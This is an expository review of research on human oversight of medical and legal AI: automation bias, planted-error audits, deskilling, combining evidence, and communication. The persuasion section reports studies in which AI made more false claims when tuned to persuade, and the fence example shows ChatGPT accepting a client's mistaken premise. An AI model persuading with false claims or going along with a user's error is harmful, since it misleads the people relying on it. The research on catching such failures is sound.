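In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI system malfunctions. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also displayed the trace of one heart sound while playing another, as a further sign of malfunction.

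Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they corrected 58% of the AI's errors there. Anyone who had realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly.

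Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. From the second block onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system led physicians to doubt themselves more than the system.

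The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could in principle explain the decline, although the participants' steady first answers are evidence against this. A more serious limit is that the AI failed quickly and completely, whereas real faults may be subtle or intermittent. The participants also lacked the other information about the patient that a physician at the bedside has.

### Why reviewers miss errors

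People who see an answer before thinking about a question tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants in the heart-sound study who answered before seeing the AI's advice still changed right answers to wrong ones.

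Reviewers may stop looking for errors when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer sees 50 cases a day, she will meet an error about once every two days. The experiments with planted errors mostly can't measure this effect because they made errors common, planting them in 30% of the mammograms in the main set and half of Qazi's cases. Participants therefore had more reason for suspicion than a radiologist at work, so correction rates in practice could be even lower. But a radiologist at work is responsible for a real patient, which could make her more careful.

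*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user approves requests without reading them closely. For similar reasons, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter think it unwise to rely on clinicians' vigilance to keep medical AI safe (*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, 2024).

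Fluent text can hide an error because a language model can present a wrong diagnosis in the same assured prose as a right one, whereas a junior doctor who is guessing may hesitate. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Invented cases in legal briefs mislead readers in much the same way. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. Researchers could test this by giving one group a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another the same diagnosis in a polished paragraph.

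A reviewer may also have no independent evidence to check the answer against. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI marks on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis it proposes for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped physicians detect cancers and polyps but has not, so far, helped them reason through open-ended cases.

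In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate agreed with the report, but only 45.3% of the time when it didn't. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

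The reports described the findings in words, so a resident who knew what those words implied had good evidence against a wrong estimate. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, which may be why experience protected them less. The comparison is rough because the residents' study had only ten participants at each level and used cases written by ChatGPT.

### Testing the remedies

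In the heart-sound study, participants did not do better when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, as they should have if anchoring were the main cause. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this gap, taken alone, could be due to chance. The result is better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it does harm.

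Recording a physician's first answer could still be useful for monitoring. A hospital that keeps the first and final answers can count how often its physicians abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues add that regular practice at unaided diagnosis may preserve skill but takes extra time.

Qazi and colleagues (2026) had a better result with nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95%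 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it gives physicians new information about which recommendations are wrong. Much of the benefit may have come from three other AI systems detecting the errors, with physicians acting on the warnings. The trial didn't test the two parts of the nudge separately. It also used errors that researchers had planted, which other models may detect easily. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, similar models may make the same mistake, and the light could then be green.

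Explanations can help a reviewer catch AI errors only if the reviewer can recognise a bad explanation, and in practice they seem to help little. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI, the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

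The evidence on training is limited. In Qazi's first trial, physicians were still susceptible to planted errors after 20 hours of AI training. Sánchez notes that because every participant had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Training in the professional task itself looks more promising, given the results for aneurysms and breast-imaging reports. But those studies compared readers who already differed in experience, so other differences between the readers could explain the results, and experience made no difference in the heart-sound study.

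Neely (2026) makes another proposal in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study. Organisations would plant known errors among the cases their reviewers see, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which a person must take over the decision from the machine. This would give an organisation a correction rate from its own ordinary work instead of from a laboratory. It might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

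An organisation needs about 100 planted errors to estimate a correction rate near 50% to within 10 points either way, which is feasible for a department but slow for one reviewer. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and someone must remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient or client. Neely's test counts only missed errors, so a reviewer could pass it by rejecting every AI answer.

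### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies describe it as the opposite of automation bias. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests that experience may make algorithm aversion worse, because experienced physicians have stronger intuitions that the machine can contradict.

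Physicians sometimes fail to use good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but Sánchez notes that they tested neither explanation.

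Physicians who ignore good AI advice are not necessarily averse to algorithms. Some may prefer their own opinion to anyone else's and would have ignored a colleague too. Testing this also requires the control that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection calls for, in which two groups receive the same correct advice, but one is told it came from a person and the other that it came from an AI.

Efforts to reduce automation bias can easily increase the rejection of good advice. Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer overrules an answer when her suspicion of it passes a threshold. Wrong answers make her more suspicious on average, but some right answers look doubtful and some wrong ones look fine.

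Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer's suspicion of its answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For right answers, the curve is centred on 0. For wrong answers, it is centred on 1 if the reviewer has weak evidence and on 2 if the evidence is strong.

| Evidence | Threshold | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
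| Weak | 2 | 16% | 2% | 105 |
| Weak | 1 | 50% | 16% | 193 |
| Strong | 2 | 50% | 2% | 70 |
| Strong | 1 | 84% | 16% | 159 |

Warning a reviewer that the AI makes mistakes lowers her threshold for overruling it. When her evidence is weak, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 triples the share of the AI's errors she corrects, but nearly doubles the total number of errors in the final decisions because she also overrules many more right answers. Reassuring her about the AI's accuracy has the opposite effect. Better evidence lets her correct more of the AI's errors without overruling more right answers.

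In the breast-imaging experiment, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for incorrect ones, while early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. Telling the early-stage residents to trust the AI less might lower both ratings, but it wouldn't teach them which estimates were wrong.

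Tests of a remedy should therefore measure its effect on right advice as well as wrong advice. The nudge trial partly does this, since half of its recommendations contained no planted errors and the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. Traffic lights and specialist training can plausibly give a reviewer better evidence about whether the advice is right. A general warning changes only her threshold for accepting it. Planted errors might do the same if reviewers never learn which answers were wrong.

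### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers could also correct a smaller share of errors over the years if they rarely do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI lose the skills they need to supervise it, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire those skills. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

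The most prominent evidence from medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

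Sánchez calls this an early signal rather than proof. The researchers didn't assign endoscopists to AI at random, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have caused some or all of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Endoscopists may have become worse at seeing polyps, or they may have searched less carefully, and the result doesn't show which.

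A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
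|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but it didn't teach them a lasting skill or measurably reduce the skill they already had. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the figure for that group is uncertain.

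The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced endoscopists, which is close to the Polish result. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so if endoscopists who are used to AI mainly miss the smallest polyps, the decline would appear only in the Polish study. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

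Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who kept working without AI over the same months. A stronger trial would assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare both groups on unaided examinations. It would also need to test both groups on cases the AI got wrong, because an endoscopist could find fewer polyps overall and still notice the ones the AI misses.

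## Context: what the professional knows and the system does not

In most of those experiments, the reviewer and the AI had the same scan or written case, but professionals at work often have information that the system doesn't.

Some of this context is missing from the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely. If the patient has rarely seen a doctor, the hospital's records may not show that she takes them, but the physician can ask her.

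Professionals also know how things work locally. A physician might know that her hospital can't arrange an urgent endoscopy at weekends, or that one colleague writes "possible pneumonia" on nearly every X-ray request, so she learns little from the phrase. These facts affect what she should do, even though they aren't about the patient.

A professional may also know what the people concerned want. One patient with a bleed might accept some extra risk to avoid a night in hospital, while another would rather stay.

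Local practices apply to many cases, so someone can write them down once and give them to the system, but facts about a patient have to be collected each time. A patient's wishes differ from both because they partly determine which decision is right. An experiment that scores physicians against a fixed diagnosis can't measure whether they know what their patients want, so nearly all of the evidence on context concerns missing facts.

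### Broken legs

The argument for relying on a reviewer's context has three premises: she has relevant information that the AI lacks, she can tell when that information should change the answer, and she combines it correctly with what the AI has worked out.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of information that an observer has and a formula lacks in 1954. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it and anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home.

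Meehl still preferred formulas for most predictions. By the time he wrote, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, although in several the clinicians had extra information. He and his colleagues later warned that people who are free to overrule a formula see too many broken legs. A real broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. A clinician's feeling that a patient is unusually determined to recover does neither, but she may treat it as the same sort of exception. (Judges who depart from risk scores may do this too.)

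Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary hospital work. It covers over 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read while a hospital system was introducing an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time and diagnosed a clot in the other 3% of cases. When those patients were scanned again within 30 days, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI.

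More than half of these overrides look wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots before the second scan, and the patients who had a second scan may not be typical. A missed embolism can kill, so it can be sensible to diagnose one that is probably not there.

The differences between radiologists are also suspicious. Some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. If they saw similar patients, real exceptions should have been about equally common for each of them. But much of the disagreement was probably about how to read the scan, not about anything else the radiologist knew. As a group, the radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned which of their objections were mistaken, or just objected less often.

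### Testing whether experts know something extra

Comparing a professional's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether she has information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on two factors, only one of which is in the algorithm's data. An expert sees both but judges only whether each is favourable or unfavourable, not by how much. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than she is because it measures its one factor precisely, but she still knows something about the other factor that no algorithm could learn from the available data.

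Their test looks for such knowledge by comparing patients who appear identical to the algorithm. Suppose two patients have the same recorded characteristics, but physicians admitted one and sent the other home. If physicians know nothing beyond those characteristics, swapping the two decisions should be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them. If swaps nearly always worsen the results, the physicians must have been using other information.

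Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for features such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a decision to send a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to come back to hospital in that time.

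Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in two, and left the number unchanged in the rest. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the physicians were very probably using information that the score lacks.

Their decisions were nevertheless less accurate than those of a simple rule that admits everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

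| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians' lower accuracy may partly reflect sensible caution. They made roughly 190 more unnecessary admissions than the rule that admits patients with scores above 1, and caught roughly 15 more patients who needed care. A hospital could reasonably accept 12 or 13 unnecessary admissions for each additional patient caught. But the swap test suggests a hospital could do better than either the physicians or the rule alone by using the score to sort most patients and the physicians' extra knowledge to separate those who look alike.

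One weakness of the test is that a physician's decision can affect the outcome, since a patient at home can't receive urgent hospital treatment. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on that treatment and that they counted patients who came back. These points reduce the problem but may not remove it. Another weakness is that the result concerns a score with nine inputs, so a more capable system might have found some of what the physicians knew elsewhere in the patient's file.

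Finding identical patients becomes impractical when the system reads whole scans or long records. Alur and colleagues' method allows a hospital to instead pair patients to whom its AI gave the same risk estimate. The hospital would then learn whether its physicians add anything to that AI's estimates, but not whether a better AI could replace what they add.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer with extra information must combine it with an answer that already reflects some of what she knows. Suppose the length of a patient's hospital stay depends on three independent factors: lab results, frailty and help at home. They contribute 60, 25 and 15 to the variance, a measure of how much stays differ between patients. The AI has information about the lab results and frailty, while the physician knows about the frailty and help at home.

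The AI misses only the effect of help at home, so its average squared error is 15. If the physician adjusted its estimate for that effect alone, the error would be zero. But suppose she estimates how far this patient's stay will differ from the average and adds the whole difference to the AI's estimate. Both estimates include frailty, so she counts it twice, and the error rises to 25, even though everything she knows is true and the AI lacks some of it.

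If the lab results had a variance of 80 and frailty a variance of only 5, the same habit would leave an error of 5, and she would improve on the AI. Adding the two estimates helps when the evidence she shares with the AI varies less than the evidence only she has.

She can also limit the error by making smaller adjustments. In the original example, adding three eighths of her estimate instead of all of it would leave an error of about 9.4, less than the AI's 15. She could do better still by finding out what information the AI has already used, so hospitals have a good reason to show reviewers that information along with the AI's conclusion.

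*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a more general account of this problem. It defines the value of a signal, such as a risk estimate or a physician's observations, as the most that someone could reduce her expected loss by using it. The marginal value of the AI's signal *A* is what it adds for someone who already has the human's signal *H*:

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

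Exchanging the letters gives what the human adds to the AI, *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*).

A signal that is nearly useless alone can be valuable when combined with another. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags her, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag her based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which might be enough to justify a risky treatment. If both relied on the same X-ray, the second flag would add very little.

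Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The paper models a person who knows her own precision and the AI's but ignores the overlap when she combines their estimates. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors in an estimate.

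The table shows the best arrangement at three levels of overlap, calculated from the paper's formulas. It assumes the human's own evidence is as precise as the general knowledge she starts with.

| Information overlap | Best arrangement as the AI becomes more precise |
|---|---|
| 45% | Human with AI, until the AI is about 1.55 times as precise as the human; then AI alone |
| 67% | Human alone, until the AI is 0.68 times as precise; then human with AI, until it is 1.10 times as precise; then AI alone |
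| 85% | Human alone, until the AI is as precise as the human; then AI alone |

When the overlap between what the person and the AI know is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because it adds more new information than it repeats. Above 50%, a weak AI makes the person less accurate. When the overlap is very high, combining the two is never the best choice, however capable the AI is.

In all three cases, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person using it only because she counts the evidence they share twice. Someone who allowed for this overlap perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI, since she would have its information and her own. The model leaves out the cost of her time.

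The paper also argues that overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, provided that it keeps drawing at random on the same kinds of source. Even so, the human has less to add as the AI improves. Suppose an AI could find 100 clues, and a physician knows 30 of them plus 20 that the AI can't reach. When the AI has found 20 of the 100, it shares about 6 with her, so she has 44 that it lacks. When it has found all 100, it shares 30 with her, so she has only 20 that it lacks. The overlap is 30% of the AI's clues in both cases, but her advantage has shrunk by more than half. She keeps those last 20 until someone gives the AI a new source, such as a recording of the consultation.

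### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the value of context. They had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with predictions from an AI that had seen only the X-ray, and some with both the history and the predictions. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results.

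A patient's history can matter a great deal when reading an X-ray. A cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's stated probability with a standard based on five chest specialists. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Access to the history reduced the radiologists' average distance from that standard by 4.0%, a small gain of roughly one percentage point out of about 22. The specialists had also read the history, so part of the gain may come from both groups relying on the same notes.

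Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' answers on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Their answers moved 18.3% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they were not simply ignoring it. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain.

The radiologists' judgments added information that the AI's predictions lacked. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The AI did so 85% of the time, and the best statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgments did so 88% of the time. Part of that gain comes from the radiologists' own reading of the image, so context accounts for only some of it.

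Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence of the same strength would deserve. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that people gave the advice too little weight, and that they gave it more if they believed the AI was more accurate.

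Giving the AI too little weight doesn't cancel out the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an image and puts the chance of the condition at 50%, while the AI's estimate from the same image is 30%. Because the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is usually more accurate than hers, she should probably lower her own. But if she treats it as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis, because 30% is three times the normal rate. Independent evidence of that strength would raise her estimate to 79%. If she gives it a quarter of the weight, her estimate rises to about 58%, which is a smaller change but still in the wrong direction.

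The radiologists made this sort of error. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that when radiologists make these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist who can see the prediction. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only one of the mistakes. They would also need to know which of their reasons the AI's prediction already reflected.

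### Giving the context to the system

One objection to relying on a reviewer for context is that a hospital could give the system the same information the reviewer has. The history that helped the radiologists consisted of words and numbers, which a machine can read. The AI lacked it mainly because American privacy rules require someone to check patients' notes by hand before researchers can use them for training.

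In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to find information that an existing recommendation has missed. In their medical example, one program estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient's heart is working poorly. The language model then reads the radiologist's report and picks out findings that the estimate doesn't already reflect. The training rewards the model only for findings that are in the report and would improve the best decision someone could make from the estimate alone. The reward therefore depends on a finding's marginal value, which also determines whether a human reviewer's knowledge is useful.

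To test the model, Guo and colleagues built a data set in which the estimate ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. They report that the model could recover the missing information. It also improved people's decisions in a controlled study of online content moderation. For the medical task, they only interviewed a cardiologist and an internist, so it is still unclear whether physicians would make better diagnoses with the model.

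A tool like this could help a reviewer avoid double counting by showing her which facts the AI hasn't used, but it could also make her unnecessary. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained another model to predict the patient's condition from the report and the estimate, without a person reading either.

The strongest reply is that someone has to obtain the information before a machine can read it. The reports in this experiment existed because radiologists had examined the X-rays and written down what they saw. If a patient has never seen a doctor, nobody has recorded that he takes blood thinners. An engineer may learn about site conditions or loads only by visiting the building. And if a patient tells his physician that he has stopped taking his pills, and she agrees to his request to leave this out of his file, only she can take it into account.

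People also leave out information because they don't know it matters. A physician might not record that her patient has just returned from a long trip, then remember it when the AI suggests an infection that is rare at home. A form she filled in beforehand would have missed the trip, but a system that asked about travel before answering might have caught it. Whether the system gets such information therefore depends partly on how well it asks questions, and on whether patients will tell a machine what they tell a person.

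Even when only a person can get the information, she doesn't have to make the final decision. She could enter what she knows and let the system combine it with everything else, which would avoid the errors that Agarwal's radiologists made. Meehl's formula couldn't have used the broken leg even if someone had reported it, because it had no input for such a fact. A modern language model could probably infer that a man with a broken leg might stay at home.

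Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may change what they report under this arrangement once they know that a machine will combine it with its own estimate. A physician who thinks the system gives her judgment too little weight might say she is 95% sure when she is 70% sure. The arrangement also works badly for information that she can't put into words or has promised not to write down. In those cases she needs the power to change the result herself.

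## Communication: drawing out information and explaining the result

A patient's wishes, or a drug he forgot to mention, can inform a decision only if someone gets him to talk about them. Someone must also explain the result and its alternatives to him, and communicate the result to the other professionals who must act on it. For example, a radiologist may tell a surgeon which of two shadows on a scan worries her.

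The case for keeping a person involved starts from the premise that a correct analysis is of little use unless someone draws out the relevant information and explains the result. Sherman Clark, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in his essay *Trust Me* that even well-informed advice is useless unless the client understands it and sees that it is trustworthy. He adds that clients under stress often have fears and aims they haven't put into words. The premise is plausible wherever someone has to choose or act on the result. It matters less for a correctly sized beam, which protects the office workers in a building even if no one explains it to them.

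The second premise is that people communicate better than machines. Clark expects AI to overtake lawyers in legal knowledge, so much of his hope for the profession depends on something like this premise. Even if it is true, the person who communicates need not be the person who reviews the decision, since a nurse could explain a result that she has no power to change. The argument also needs a reason to give both jobs to one person.

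### Getting the facts out of people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

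| Who answered | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73% |
| Participants, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The participants who used a model did worse at this than those who didn't. The first drop in the table probably comes mostly from a failure to draw out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant facts, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those. The second, larger drop is a failure of explanation. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions on participants' final lists, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

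The experiment can't show that physicians would have done better, because no group talked to one. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also now old, and newer ones may ask more questions. On the other hand, the participants had all the facts in front of them, whereas real patients must first notice their symptoms.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The scores were higher than real people's and only weakly predicted them. Tests that use patient actors may have a similar weakness, because an actor knows which facts belong to the case.

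A professional may also notice that the client has misunderstood his own problem. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected answers from lawyers and ChatGPT-4o to the same 18 questions about British law. One person wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT accepted this and advised him to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The client then knows to check whether either exception applies, although the lawyer could not ask him in this format.

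### Comparing replies with the source hidden

In the best-known comparison of written replies, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 answer health questions that volunteer physicians had already answered on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies, nearly all blinded, and 13 favoured the AI. The pooled advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. Newer models also do well against volunteers on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors gave physicians' replies significantly more negative ratings than replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in nine of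 ten categories.

Physicians answering strangers for free are a weak standard of comparison. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) repeated the 2023 comparison with members of the public and got the same result. It found that the chatbot's replies contained more reassurance, more praise for seeking help and more medical information, and seemed less hurried. In a plastic surgery study that Howcroft and colleagues include, ChatGPT's full replies beat the clinicians' replies, but its brief ones did not differ significantly from them. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from having more time. Few physicians have ten minutes per message, but one who did might match it.

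In law, Schneiders and colleagues asked members of the public how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. When participants didn't know the source, their confidence averaged 7.23 on a nine-point scale for ChatGPT's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. The difference was smaller in a second experiment, but in the same direction. Confidence is a questionable measure here because someone who confidently followed the fence advice might have taken down a fence he was entitled to build.

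Human writers have done better when the readers were other professionals. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with those of a German hospital's advice centre on 70 questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to the centre. All three medical evaluators preferred the centre's answers and found fewer factual errors in them. The result is mainly of historical interest because the study used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The evaluators could also nearly always tell which answers ChatGPT had written, and a senior physician had approved every answer from the centre.

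*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a more recent blinded comparison in which physicians rated answers to complex medical questions. They rated human answers higher for reliability and clarity, though overall scores did not differ significantly. The evidence is weak because there were only 25 ratings of human answers, but it makes sense that expert readers would care less about warmth and more about reliability.

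### Persuading and informing

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the University of Oxford tested AI against people who persuade for a living or in competition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

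In one experiment, 56 elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policy questions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

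The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Providing more facts does not necessarily mean that AI explains things better. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as true ones. In an earlier set of experiments with 19 language models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and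 prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

Informing a listener, unlike persuading him, succeeds when he can choose according to his own aims, even if he then rejects the speaker's recommendation. Suppose 100 patients can have either surgery or monitoring, and half would choose each if they understood both. A message that leads 80 of them to choose surgery is very persuasive, but at least 30 of those patients would have chosen monitoring if they had understood both options. A 50-50 split could also hide mistakes in both directions, so a good test would compare each patient's choice with what that patient cares about.

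A physician's charm can mislead patients in the same way. The persuasion experiments therefore undermine the claim that people are better than AI at persuading others, but they don't show which is better at informing them.

### Measuring what people understand

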